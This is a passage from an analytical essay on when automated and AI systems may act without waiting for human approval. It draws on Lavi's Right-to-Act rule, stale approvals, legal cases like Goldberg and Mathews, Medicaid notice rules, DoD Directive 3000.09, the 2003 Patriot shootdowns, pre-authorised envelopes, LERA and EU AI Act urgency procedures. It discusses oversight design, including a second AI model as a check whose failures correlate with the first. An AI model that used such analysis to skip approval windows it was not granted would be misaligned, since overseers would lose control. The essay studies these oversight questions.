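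Both companies lean towards blocking, which suits payments and deletions better than defensive actions. If an agent proposes to disconnect a hacked server at 3 a.m. and nobody answers, blocking the action leaves the hacker connected. Isolating the server from the internet while keeping it running might be a better default.

### The Right-to-Act proposal

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule that would treat not acting as a legitimate result instead of an error. An action goes ahead only if it meets every required condition:

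D(a) = ALLOW if C₁(a) = C₂(a) = … = Cₙ(a) = 1, and NON-ACTION otherwise

Here, a is the proposed action, and each C equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions might cover evidence, authority or timing. If the system doesn't act, it can defer the decision, escalate it, or request information.

Lavi contrasts this rule with a score that lets strong signals make up for a missing one. Suppose fraud software gives equal weight to automated flags, similarity to known fraud, model confidence and a check of the shop's circumstances, and suspends any shop that scores at least 70%. A shop with full marks on the first three gets 75%, so the software suspends it even if nobody has checked its circumstances. If that check were required, the software would have to escalate the case or request information instead. Requiring full marks on every signal would have the same effect,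 but the score would then be equivalent to Lavi's rule.

The rule would also apply to an unanswered window if a person's approval were one of the conditions. The three outcomes are more useful than a plain timeout because they call for different remedies. A suspension waiting for an absent reviewer needs another reviewer, but one that lacks the shop's sales records needs those records, and sending it to a manager wouldn't help.

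However, deferring, escalating and requesting information all hold an action, and Lavi sets no time limit for any of them, so a deferred account suspension could stay deferred forever. None of the three puts the system in a safe state, so the rule as it stands would be dangerous in a moving car. Lavi also lets each field choose the conditions and illustrates the rule with a hypothetical suspension, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would block correct actions.

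### Backlogs and stale approvals

Holding an action can lead to a backlog. If a company's agents request 10,000 approvals a week and 15% go unanswered, 1,500 requests join the backlog every week. With a seven-day limit, about 1,500 of these neglected requests are pending at any time. Without a limit, 78,000 accumulate in a year. Reviewers have to find the urgent requests among them, and a manager who wants to clear the backlog may approve the whole list.

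A time limit keeps the backlog from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't help reviewers answer more requests. The company could also cap each agent's pending requests, so that an agent at the cap has to stop proposing new actions. This would slow the agents to a pace the reviewers can manage. Sorting the list by deadline would also help, since the oldest request is not always closest to its point of no return.

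Long waits also make it more likely that the facts will change before someone approves a request. Suppose that on Monday an agent finds a database that nobody has used for a year and asks for permission to delete it. On Wednesday another team starts storing customer orders there. On Friday a manager reads in the request that the database is unused, and approves the deletion. Her decision is reasonable given what she read, but the request is out of date. Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use".

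Cloudflare's expense example can process an outdated claim. The code checks the claim, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the original copy without rechecking it. In the meantime, the employee might have withdrawn the claim or received the money another way. If 2% of pending requests become outdated each day, about 13% are outdated after a week.

The remedy is to recheck the relevant facts just before acting on the approval. If the database now contains customer orders, the system should discard the manager's approval and send her a new request. An approval can also be set to expire, and tying it to one exact transaction helps keep the agent from using it for another. The recheck takes only moments when software can do it, but the system may have no record of which facts the manager relied on. Asking her to name them would make the check more useful but take more of her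 time.

### Pausing instead of stopping

Even when a reviewer answers in time, stopping the system completely may be her only option, and somebody then has to remember to restart it. Herrmann gives the example of automatic emergency brakes in lorries. The system can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off near junctions. They occasionally forget to switch it on again, which increases the risk of a serious collision later in the journey.

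Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time. When the time runs out, the system switches itself back on and signals this to the driver. The driver might have a minute to get past the junction, after which the brakes would protect her again even if she did nothing. The system stays active in the background during the pause, so it can resume immediately, without a lengthy restart.

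People may also be more willing to intervene if a pause causes little disruption. Herrmann notes that they tend to avoid an emergency stop when it is very disruptive, and may let a bad process run or find an unofficial way around it. A pause can also apply to a single decision. For example, a manager could reject an automatic order for goods until a storm has passed, and the software would then reconsider it. If people pause a system routinely, that is a sign that the system itself needs changing.

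Automatic resumption is itself a default on expiry, and it makes sense only if the reason for the pause has gone by the time the pause ends. If the fraud reviewer pauses all suspensions for half an hour because she suspects faulty data, and then gets stuck in a meeting, the software will start suspending honest shops again. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, a car that has made a minimum-risk manoeuvre may not move again without the driver's input. Herrmann's proposal is based on examples and theory rather than a trial comparing the two approaches. Automatic resumption seems better when the main danger is that someone will forget to restore a protection, as with the lorry's brakes. When the system itself may be faulty, it should stay paused until somebody has checked it.

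## When the window may be skipped

A default on expiry applies when a person has had a chance to answer and hasn't taken it. A bypass removes some or all of that chance, so it needs its own reason. There are five main reasons: the effect comes faster than a person can respond, waiting causes serious harm, a warning would defeat the purpose, the organisation can't reach anyone with authority, or the facts leave nothing to decide. This list isn't standard, but US benefit law and air defence together provide examples of every reason except the third, which thefts and police searches illustrate better.

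### Five grounds and a test for each

An organisation that has skipped a window can always claim that it had no choice. An auditor, a court or the person harmed needs a way to check that claim without relying on the organisation's opinion.

| Ground | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Too fast for a person | Was the time available shorter than the measured time required, counting from the earliest moment the system could have given notice? |
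| Waiting causes serious harm | On the evidence at the time, would the wait have cost more than a review could save, and would every milder step have failed to prevent the loss? |
| Warning defeats the purpose | What could the warned person have done to frustrate the action, and could somebody else have reviewed it without her knowing? |
| Nobody within reach | Whom did the system try to contact, and would the effect have come before any of them could answer? |
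| Nothing to decide | Does an independent source confirm the facts, and do the rules allow only one outcome? |

The speed test counts from the earliest possible notice because an organisation can create its own emergencies. For example, the payment company's reviewer may have no time left because the fraud alert sat in a queue for 20 minutes. Even a real shortage of time doesn't always justify sending no notice. With a median response time of 60 seconds and the spread used earlier (σ = 0.7), about 16% of responses would still arrive within a 30-second window. If the action isn't due until those 30 seconds are up, sending the notice has almost no downside apart from the risk of a mistaken cancellation. An emergency manoeuvre in an automated car is different, because every moment of delay makes the collision harder to avoid.

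*North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908) shows why the test for harmful delay includes a check for milder steps. City inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company argued that there was no emergency, since the poultry would stay in the same condition in cold storage for three months, long enough for a hearing. The US Supreme Court allowed the city to act first because the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. The test in the table is stricter than the Court's, and the inspectors would probably have failed it, because sealing the storeroom would have protected the public until somebody could examine the poultry.

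The fraud desk has a similar option, which is to block withdrawals instead of imposing a full suspension. The earlier figures put the value of a review at $502, so a theft in progress that costs $1,500 during the wait justifies a bypass. But a block on withdrawals would stop most of that loss, so the company would have grounds to bypass the window for the block but not for the full suspension.

A warning is usually dangerous because the person affected by the action might respond to it. If the company tells a thief that it will freeze her account in half an hour, she will empty it. That's a good reason to keep the notice from her, but the reviewer can still see it. Police search warrants work this way. A judge considers the application before the search, and the suspect learns of it when officers arrive. The danger of a warning therefore justifies skipping the reviewer's window only if the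 reviewer might tip off the suspect.

When an organisation claims that it couldn't reach anyone, the contact log matters more than the explanation. If each of two reviewers is out of reach 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be out of reach only 0.25% of the time, so an organisation that makes this claim every night has a staffing problem rather than an emergency.

The claim that there is nothing to decide depends entirely on the facts being right, although it looks the safest of the five. A reviewer has little to consider when a customer has signed a request to close her account. With a fraud score, however high, the reviewer still has to consider whether there was fraud, because the score is only the software's estimate of that.

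### Welfare and disability benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way officials ended their welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let recipients object in writing, but they could appear in person before a decision-maker only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that constitutional due process required a hearing before the payments stopped. Recipients had to be able to speak, present evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial official.

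The Court was mainly concerned that an eligible person wrongly cut off from welfare could be left without food or rent while she tried to prove the mistake, because recipients had almost no other income. It accepted that hearings would cost money and that the state probably couldn't recover payments made to people who turned out to be ineligible, but it thought prompt hearings could reduce the cost. In dissent, Justice Black predicted that a government unable to remove people quickly would take longer to admit them, so protecting existing recipients would leave needy applicants waiting longer for aid.

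Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) produced the opposite result for disability insurance. A state agency reviewed George Eldridge's medical condition, told him that it considered his disability to have ended, and gave him a chance to reply in writing. His payments then stopped before any hearing. The Court upheld this procedure and set out three factors to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects
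- the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the administrative and financial burden of those safeguards

These factors resemble the terms of the cost-benefit inequality. The private interest corresponds roughly to H, the harm from a wrong action. The risk of error and the value of another safeguard correspond to p and q, and the government's burden corresponds to the costs of waiting. The Court made no calculation, but it reached its result by judging the first two factors to be lower than in *Goldberg*. Disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need, so the Court expected many recipients to have other means of support. It also thought doctors' written reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than the credibility disputes common in welfare cases, so a hearing would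 add less.

Both findings are open to challenge. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won later, but the Court acknowledged that the wait for a final decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped. Back payments can restore the money without undoing such losses.

The error rate was just as uncertain. The parties' figures for how often officials reversed decisions to stop payments ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. The higher figure covered only people who appealed, whose cases probably included more mistakes than average. The lower figure treated everyone who didn't appeal as correctly cut off, although some may have been too ill to appeal. All else equal, using the higher figure makes the estimated value of a hearing almost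 eighteen times as large.

### The Medicaid notice rules

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, has rules that turn the idea behind *Goldberg* into fixed times and exceptions. Under 42 CFR 431.211, a state or local agency must send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces a person's benefits. Under 431.230, if she requests a hearing before the date of the action, her services must generally continue until the hearing decision. The rules therefore give her a veto window, but the veto lasts only until that decision. If she loses, the agency may try to recover the cost of the extra services, which could deter people with a good case who can't afford the risk.

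The exceptions in 431.213 let the agency send notice as late as the date of the action. Most of them correspond to one of the five grounds.

| Exception | Ground |
|---|---|
| The agency has confirmed that the beneficiary is dead | Nothing to decide |
| She has signed a clear statement giving up services, or supplying facts that she understands must end them | Nothing to decide |
| Another state or local area has accepted her for Medicaid | Nothing to decide |
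| She has entered an institution where the plan doesn't cover her for further services | Nothing to decide |
| Her doctor has prescribed a different level of care | Nothing for the agency to decide |
| Mail to her comes back and nobody knows where she is | Nobody within reach |

The other two exceptions cover admission to and transfer from nursing homes. An outsider can check almost everything on the list against a document, such as a death certificate or a signed letter. An agency can't add a case just because it seems urgent.

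The checks still have to be done properly, especially by software, and a database match alone is not enough to confirm a death. Suppose a computer match identifies 10,000 beneficiaries as dead and is right 99.7% of the time. If the agency treats each match as confirmation, 30 living people lose their health cover without warning. A ten-day notice would give them a chance to object. It would cost little because the other 9,970 aren't using services, though the agency might pay a few of their insurance premiums for slightly longer.

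The rule on missing people also limits the harm from a wrong assumption. If the agency learns where the beneficiary is while she is still eligible, it must restore the services it stopped. An agency that acts without the required advance notice also generally has to restore services until the hearing decision, if the beneficiary asks for a hearing soon enough and the dispute isn't only about law or policy.

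The exception for probable fraud is narrower. Under 431.214, the agency may shorten the notice from ten days to five if it has facts indicating fraud by the beneficiary and has verified them, if possible, through secondary sources. The programme loses money while it waits. But unlike a thief who can empty an account, a warned beneficiary can only go on using services for a few more days, so the case for secrecy is weak and a shorter window is enough.

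The five days may give recipients less time to respond than they appear to. The period runs from when the agency sends the notice, and another Medicaid rule presumes that a notice arrives five days after its date. On that assumption, the normal ten-day notice leaves five days to request a hearing, and the fraud notice leaves none. The fraud reviewer whose message took three minutes to arrive also lost time to delivery, but here the delay could use up the whole window.

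The continuation of benefits also has an exception. The agency may stop services before the hearing decision if it becomes clear at the hearing that the only issue is one of federal or state law or policy. In that case, no facts about the beneficiary are in dispute, so her own evidence can't change the result, although she may still be right about the law.

Other agencies leave exceptions much more open. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output when denying government benefits. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. An auditor could read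 those reasons, but without a list of acceptable grounds, she would have no fixed standard for judging them.

### Air defence and Directive 3000.09

Air defence is the usual example of an effect that comes too fast for a person to respond to. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, and an attacker can fire several at once, so a person who could assess one in time might not be able to assess ten.

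Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but the weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, the phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

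An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action, normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. An operator must supervise the weapon, which may attack only "materiel targets", meaning objects such as missiles rather than people. It must also be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a crewed vehicle or vessel, or on an installation with people in it. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The department must document that a weapon falls within an exemption, both before development and before fielding, which gives outsiders a record to check.

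This exemption removes a review that would take place long before combat. The operator stays, but once an operator-supervised weapon is active, it can fire without her approval, and her role is to intervene if something goes wrong. If she gets no notice before the weapon fires, she has an emergency stop rather than a response window. The directive does set some limits in advance, requiring the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else end the attack or request more input.

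The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Such a waiver assumes that waiting for the review would cause serious harm, which an outsider could test only by comparing the length of the review with the threat in the meantime. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale, the weapon involved and the expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The report can arrive after the weapon is in use, so it doesn't give Congress a veto window.

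The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it is still in force. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition without giving anyone time to act before it fires.

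A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine's claim about speed may be true, but it couldn't justify a particular bypass, because the test depends on how much time a specific threat allows and how long trained operators take to respond to it.

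On 28 September 2026, the defence secretary signed a memo that takes a similar approach to approving equipment for defence against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approving authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The memo doesn't change the rules on using the equipment in operations, but it makes refusing a request harder than approving it, so an official short of time may approve a doubtful system to avoid writing an explanation.

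### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the F/A-18 had been mistaken for an Iraqi missile.

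The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) describes the first case. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted criteria that were too broad. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

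A person decided to launch, so this was not strictly a bypass. A minute was enough time for the crew to respond, but not to discover the mistake with the information they had. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The summary also concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have had the kind of option value that Arrow and Fisher described, because better information was about to arrive by itself. But if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, waiting could have killed the crew.

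In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's overall performance in the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But in this war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

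The share of alarms that are false depends on how many friendly sorties there are for each enemy missile. Suppose the system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, only about one alarm in 220 would have been false. The software would be equally accurate in both wars, but firing without a careful check would be far more dangerous in the first. A measurement of speed therefore isn't enough to decide whether to skip a window, because the chance that the proposed action is wrong can change from one deployment to the next.

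### The pre-authorised envelope

If there is no time to consult a person about each action, a person can define beforehand an envelope of actions the system may take without asking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) develops this idea for computer security. For example, an envelope might let defensive software slow down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords, or disconnect a computer that is leaking data. The software would act immediately, and people would audit a sample of its actions later. The software needs approval for any action outside the envelope, even when there is no time to get it.

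Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy an action should have. The table applies them to an automatic block on withdrawals at the payment company, where a thief could empty an account in three minutes and the reviewer needs 15.

| Criterion | What it measures | Block on withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Severity of the harm if the action is wrong | Low: about $1,000 for an honest shop |
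| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it | High: staff can lift the block at once |
| Time-criticality | Decision window divided by the time a competent person needs for review | High: 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 |
| Verifiability | Whether an independent check exists | Low: bank records show the transfers but not who ordered them |
| Adversarial exposure | Whether an attacker can influence the inputs | High: thieves can imitate normal sales |

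The lower the ratio of window length to review time, the higher the time-criticality. Below 1, the window closes before a competent reviewer can finish, so the options are to use a pre-authorised envelope or not to automate the action. Even a ratio of 1 leaves no margin for slower reviewers.

Verifiability depends partly on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose the company adds a second AI model to check the first, and it misses 10% of the mistakes that testers plant but 30% of the mistakes that the first model actually makes. Ghanem's measure of shared failure, ρ, is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. A value of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently. At 3, the second model is a much weaker check than its results on planted mistakes suggest, perhaps because both models learned from the same data. The same problem affects the claim that there is nothing to decide, because if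 two databases copy from the same source, their agreement is not independent evidence.

Ghanem's rules allow an envelope if there is no time for a person to review the action and the action is either reversible or verifiable. The block on withdrawals qualifies because staff can reverse it. But under another rule, an action with low verifiability and high adversarial exposure should be left to a person, with the software only providing information. The block meets both sets of conditions, and the rules don't specify which takes priority. Ghanem's examples suggest that reversibility does, since they allow software to block a suspicious internet source as long as the block expires automatically.

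The second inconsistency is that Ghanem calls reversibility the defining property of actions inside the envelope, but under the rules an action can qualify by being verifiable instead. Software could then take an irreversible action in an emergency if an independent check had confirmed that it was right. That may be sensible, but it's a much bigger permission than letting software impose blocks that staff can lift.

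In the Tornado case, the criteria would keep the missile launch out of the envelope because a launch is irreversible and the one independent check, the electronic query, had failed. But none of the five criteria covers the harm if the system fails to act, which mattered to the crew. "Consequence" covers only the harm if an action is wrong. Ghanem accepts elsewhere that more autonomy may be justified when delay benefits an attacker, and warns that physical systems would need a separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible. The framework is a conceptual proposal, and Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" and "low".

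An envelope can also go out of date while the system is acting within it. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It isn't clear whether the approval still covers a tank found alone nearby, or who would be responsible if the drones attacked it unlawfully. An envelope defined by place and time might include the tank, while one defined by the original formation might not. Whoever writes the envelope needs to settle this in advance, since nobody will have time during the attack.

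### Judgement at design time or before every action

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that decisions made in advance are generally better than last-minute ones. He says human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because operators have little time and incomplete information. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van and have to judge each van by its movements, timing and surroundings. If these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, a model could use them too, and if they aren't, a tired soldier's intuition is no basis for a life-and-death decision.

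Any way of choosing targets will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes hit an innocent person, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should set this balance in advance, not leave it to whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each decision. Designers, buyers and commanders would all be accountable, to a degree that depended on whether they had made an honest mistake or been negligent.

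The Tornado case supports part of this argument. The crew had the final decision, but without better information they couldn't correct the system's mistake within a minute. However, Santoro's case against overrides assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. A crew with a good link to headquarters might have learned that a friendly aircraft was approaching, and their decision would then have been worth waiting for. A fraud reviewer's decision can be worth waiting for in the same way if the reviewer can phone the shopkeeper.

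The Patriots also show how a reasonable design decision can become a bad one. Their designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries operated among many friendly aircraft. Santoro's monitors are meant to detect such a mismatch, but they need enough cases to establish a pattern. If a system makes a fatal mistake only once in thousands of flights, the first sign may be a death. Patriots shot down the F/A-18 ten days after the Tornado.

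*LERA* (Liu, 2026), by contrast, allows no emergency exception. Liu argues that most automated systems can act unless somebody interrupts them, and that human approval is an extra step that people can skip under pressure. Under LERA, one part of the system would instead judge whether an action should happen at all, and a separate gate would block the action until it received that judgement. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which passes no current until somebody closes it. Liu accepts the resulting delay to preserve accountability for irreversible actions.

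Liu's rule makes more sense for actions that start something hazardous than for actions that stop it. It would prevent engineers from quietly weakening an approval gate, for example by setting the delay to zero on a busy night, and it would suit an agent trying to delete a database. Like Lavi's rule, though, it would be dangerous for protective actions such as emergency braking. Circuit breakers work on the same distinction, opening automatically when the current is too high but needing a deliberate act to close after a fault.

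Liu also leaves open who or what makes the judgement, which creates a dilemma. If an officer's approval of a whole class of actions in the morning counts as judgement for each one in the afternoon, LERA permits pre-authorised envelopes and the disagreement with Santoro mostly disappears. If every action needs a new judgement based on its own circumstances, LERA rules out automatic missile defence and emergency braking. Liu defines judgement as sensitive to context and refuses to delegate it to the system's internal logic, both of which point towards the stricter reading.

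Another weakness is that LERA checks only whether someone has made a judgement, not whether the judgement is good. Liu acknowledges this and treats the quality of judgement as a separate problem. The crew that destroyed the Tornado could have satisfied the rule, because they judged that they should fire and only then launched the missile. A reviewer who approves every suspension after two seconds could also satisfy it.

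Neither position works for every action. Where an action is easy to undo and review would take too long, Santoro's preference for advance decisions is more convincing, and an envelope with regular audits is probably enough. Where an action is irreversible and can safely wait, Liu's gate is better, if the person has the time and information to use it. The hard cases are irreversible actions that can't wait, such as firing at an apparent missile. A rule against all bypasses would leave the people under attack undefended, but a permanent authorisation could outlast the conditions that justified it. Whoever authorises such a system should therefore specify the place, period and kind of threat, and decide again when any of these changes. Under that rule, the Patriots would have needed a new decision once it was clear that almost everything in the sky was friendly.

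## Who may authorise a bypass, and within what limits

A good reason for skipping a window doesn't determine who may skip it. If any employee of the payment company could block an account whenever they suspected a theft, the reviewer's window would protect shopkeepers only when no employee suspected one. Several fields have rules for setting aside a safeguard in similar cases. Most of these rules concern police officers, reactor operators and pilots rather than fraud software, but together they suggest what a governed bypass has to contain.

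### The AI Act's urgency procedure

The EU's AI Act restricts police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which usually means cameras that compare passers-by with a list of faces. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an attack, and only where national law allows it. *Article 5* also requires them to get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. They need this approval to switch the system on, but not for each match it produces.

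In an urgent case, Article 5(3) lets the police start without approval:

1. The police switch the system on. They must be able to justify the urgency.
2. They request approval without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. They must explain why they couldn't ask earlier.
3. The judge or authority applies the usual test, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. There must be objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate.
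4. If the answer is no, the police must stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs.

Having to explain the delay makes it harder for the police to create an emergency by applying late. The European Commission's *Recital 35* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory passages, adds that urgent use should be kept to "the absolute minimum necessary". National law sets the safeguards, but the police specify how these apply in each urgent case, so they partly set the limits on their own use of the exception.

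Article 5(3) requires the police to request approval within 24 hours, but it doesn't limit unapproved use to 24 hours or set a deadline for the judge's answer, although national law could set one. If the police switch on cameras at a railway station at 8 a.m. on Monday, apply at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and get a refusal at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the cameras will have run for 57 hours without approval.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* limits deletion to what the system captured and produced during the unauthorised use. It exempts input that the police acquired lawfully under another law, so they could presumably keep suspects' photographs that they already held. The recital also prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, even in urgent cases.

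### Two-person checks and unassessed systems

Article 14(5) of the Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

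Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker, like the fraud reviewer, catches 60% of errors. One checker would let 40 false matches through, while two working independently would let through 16. The second checker would also raise the share of correct matches rejected from 5% to nearly 10%. The exception therefore matters a good deal. Unlike the urgency procedure, it is a standing exemption rather than a bypass for a particular case. Lawmakers grant it in advance for a whole category of use, with no emergency required and no expiry date.

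Under Article 46, a national regulator may authorise the use of a specific high-risk system before it has passed a conformity assessment. This assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The authorisation must be for a limited period and for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system first and apply for authorisation during or after that use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. The procedure is much like the one for biometric identification, except that the authorities must apply "without undue delay" rather than within 24 hours.

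Not all of these rules apply yet. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two prohibitions that a 2026 amendment added to Article 5, but the amendment's postponements concern the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include the two-person check. Article 46 relaxes an assessment against the postponed requirements, so it should have little practical effect on these systems until then. In the meantime, the AI Act requires police to get a judge's approval before switching on the cameras, but not a second officer's confirmation before stopping somebody.

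### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

The licence of a US nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and prescribe what to do when equipment fails. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used to forbid any departure from them. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to force cooling water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the NRC licensed the plant, and the specifications prohibited isolating the tanks.

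Denton (1982), in *Publication of Proposed Rule on Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications*, relayed the NRC's reasons for allowing exceptions to licence conditions. Emergencies can involve several failures at once or take a course that the written procedures don't cover. A routine equipment test that falls due during an accident could distract the crew or put a needed pump out of use. Operators were understandably reluctant to break the terms of their licence, but strict compliance could stop them from protecting the public.

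The rule, now 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows "reasonable action" that departs from the licence in an emergency if two conditions hold. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Because only immediately apparent alternatives count, the crew doesn't have to search at length for one, and a better option discovered the next day doesn't make their choice a violation.

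Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the action before the crew takes it. A review group that studied Three Mile Island had recommended requiring agreement from the most senior people available at both the plant and the NRC. The NRC rejected the requirement for its own staff's approval because such approval would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure, it would tend to shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and the NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge the action. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the specifications.

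The most senior person available may not be the most expert. In its draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC explained that a senior operator is the lowest rank that may approve a departure. If more senior plant staff are available, the decision passes to them, even if they have no operator's licence, and they don't need a senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required both approvals, and the NRC allowed plants to keep that practice. Gilinsky's argument is a good reason to keep requiring both when there is time, since a site director may have a better view of the whole emergency but know less about why a particular limit exists.

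The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the plant to report any departure from its technical specifications to the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most. The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days. The 1982 proposal promised that each departure would be carefully reviewed, with enforcement only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. It also acknowledged that it gave plants little guidance on recognising a qualifying emergency, and gave NRC staff no standard for deciding when to take enforcement action.

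The NRC kept the basic design in March 2026, when it introduced an optional licensing framework for commercial plants that is meant to suit any reactor technology (eCFR, 2026). *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* repeats the emergency rule almost word for word. The framework also keeps the one-hour report. The main difference is that a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve a departure, instead of a senior operator, at plants whose safety depends less on operators' actions.

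### Pilots, chemical plants and computer access

A pilot has wider authority and fewer checks. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action deviate from any of the general flight rules in its part of the regulations, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot needs no one's approval and has to send a written report only if the head of the FAA, the aviation regulator, requests one.

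This leniency makes sense in a cockpit. The pilot can see what is happening, has trained for emergencies, and will probably be hurt if she gets it wrong. A fraud manager who skips a shopkeeper's response window bears almost none of the harm from a mistake, so the company shouldn't give her as much freedom as a pilot has.

Bypasses at chemical plants are usually planned. A refinery might have a sensor that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, and engineers sometimes have to disable it for testing or repair. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, lets the plant keep running during the bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. For instance, an operator might watch a separate pressure gauge and stand ready to close the valve by hand. The standard also requires authorisation, a maximum duration and an entry in a bypass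 log. Engineers can meet these conditions because they know about the work beforehand, but a pilot whose engine is on fire could not.

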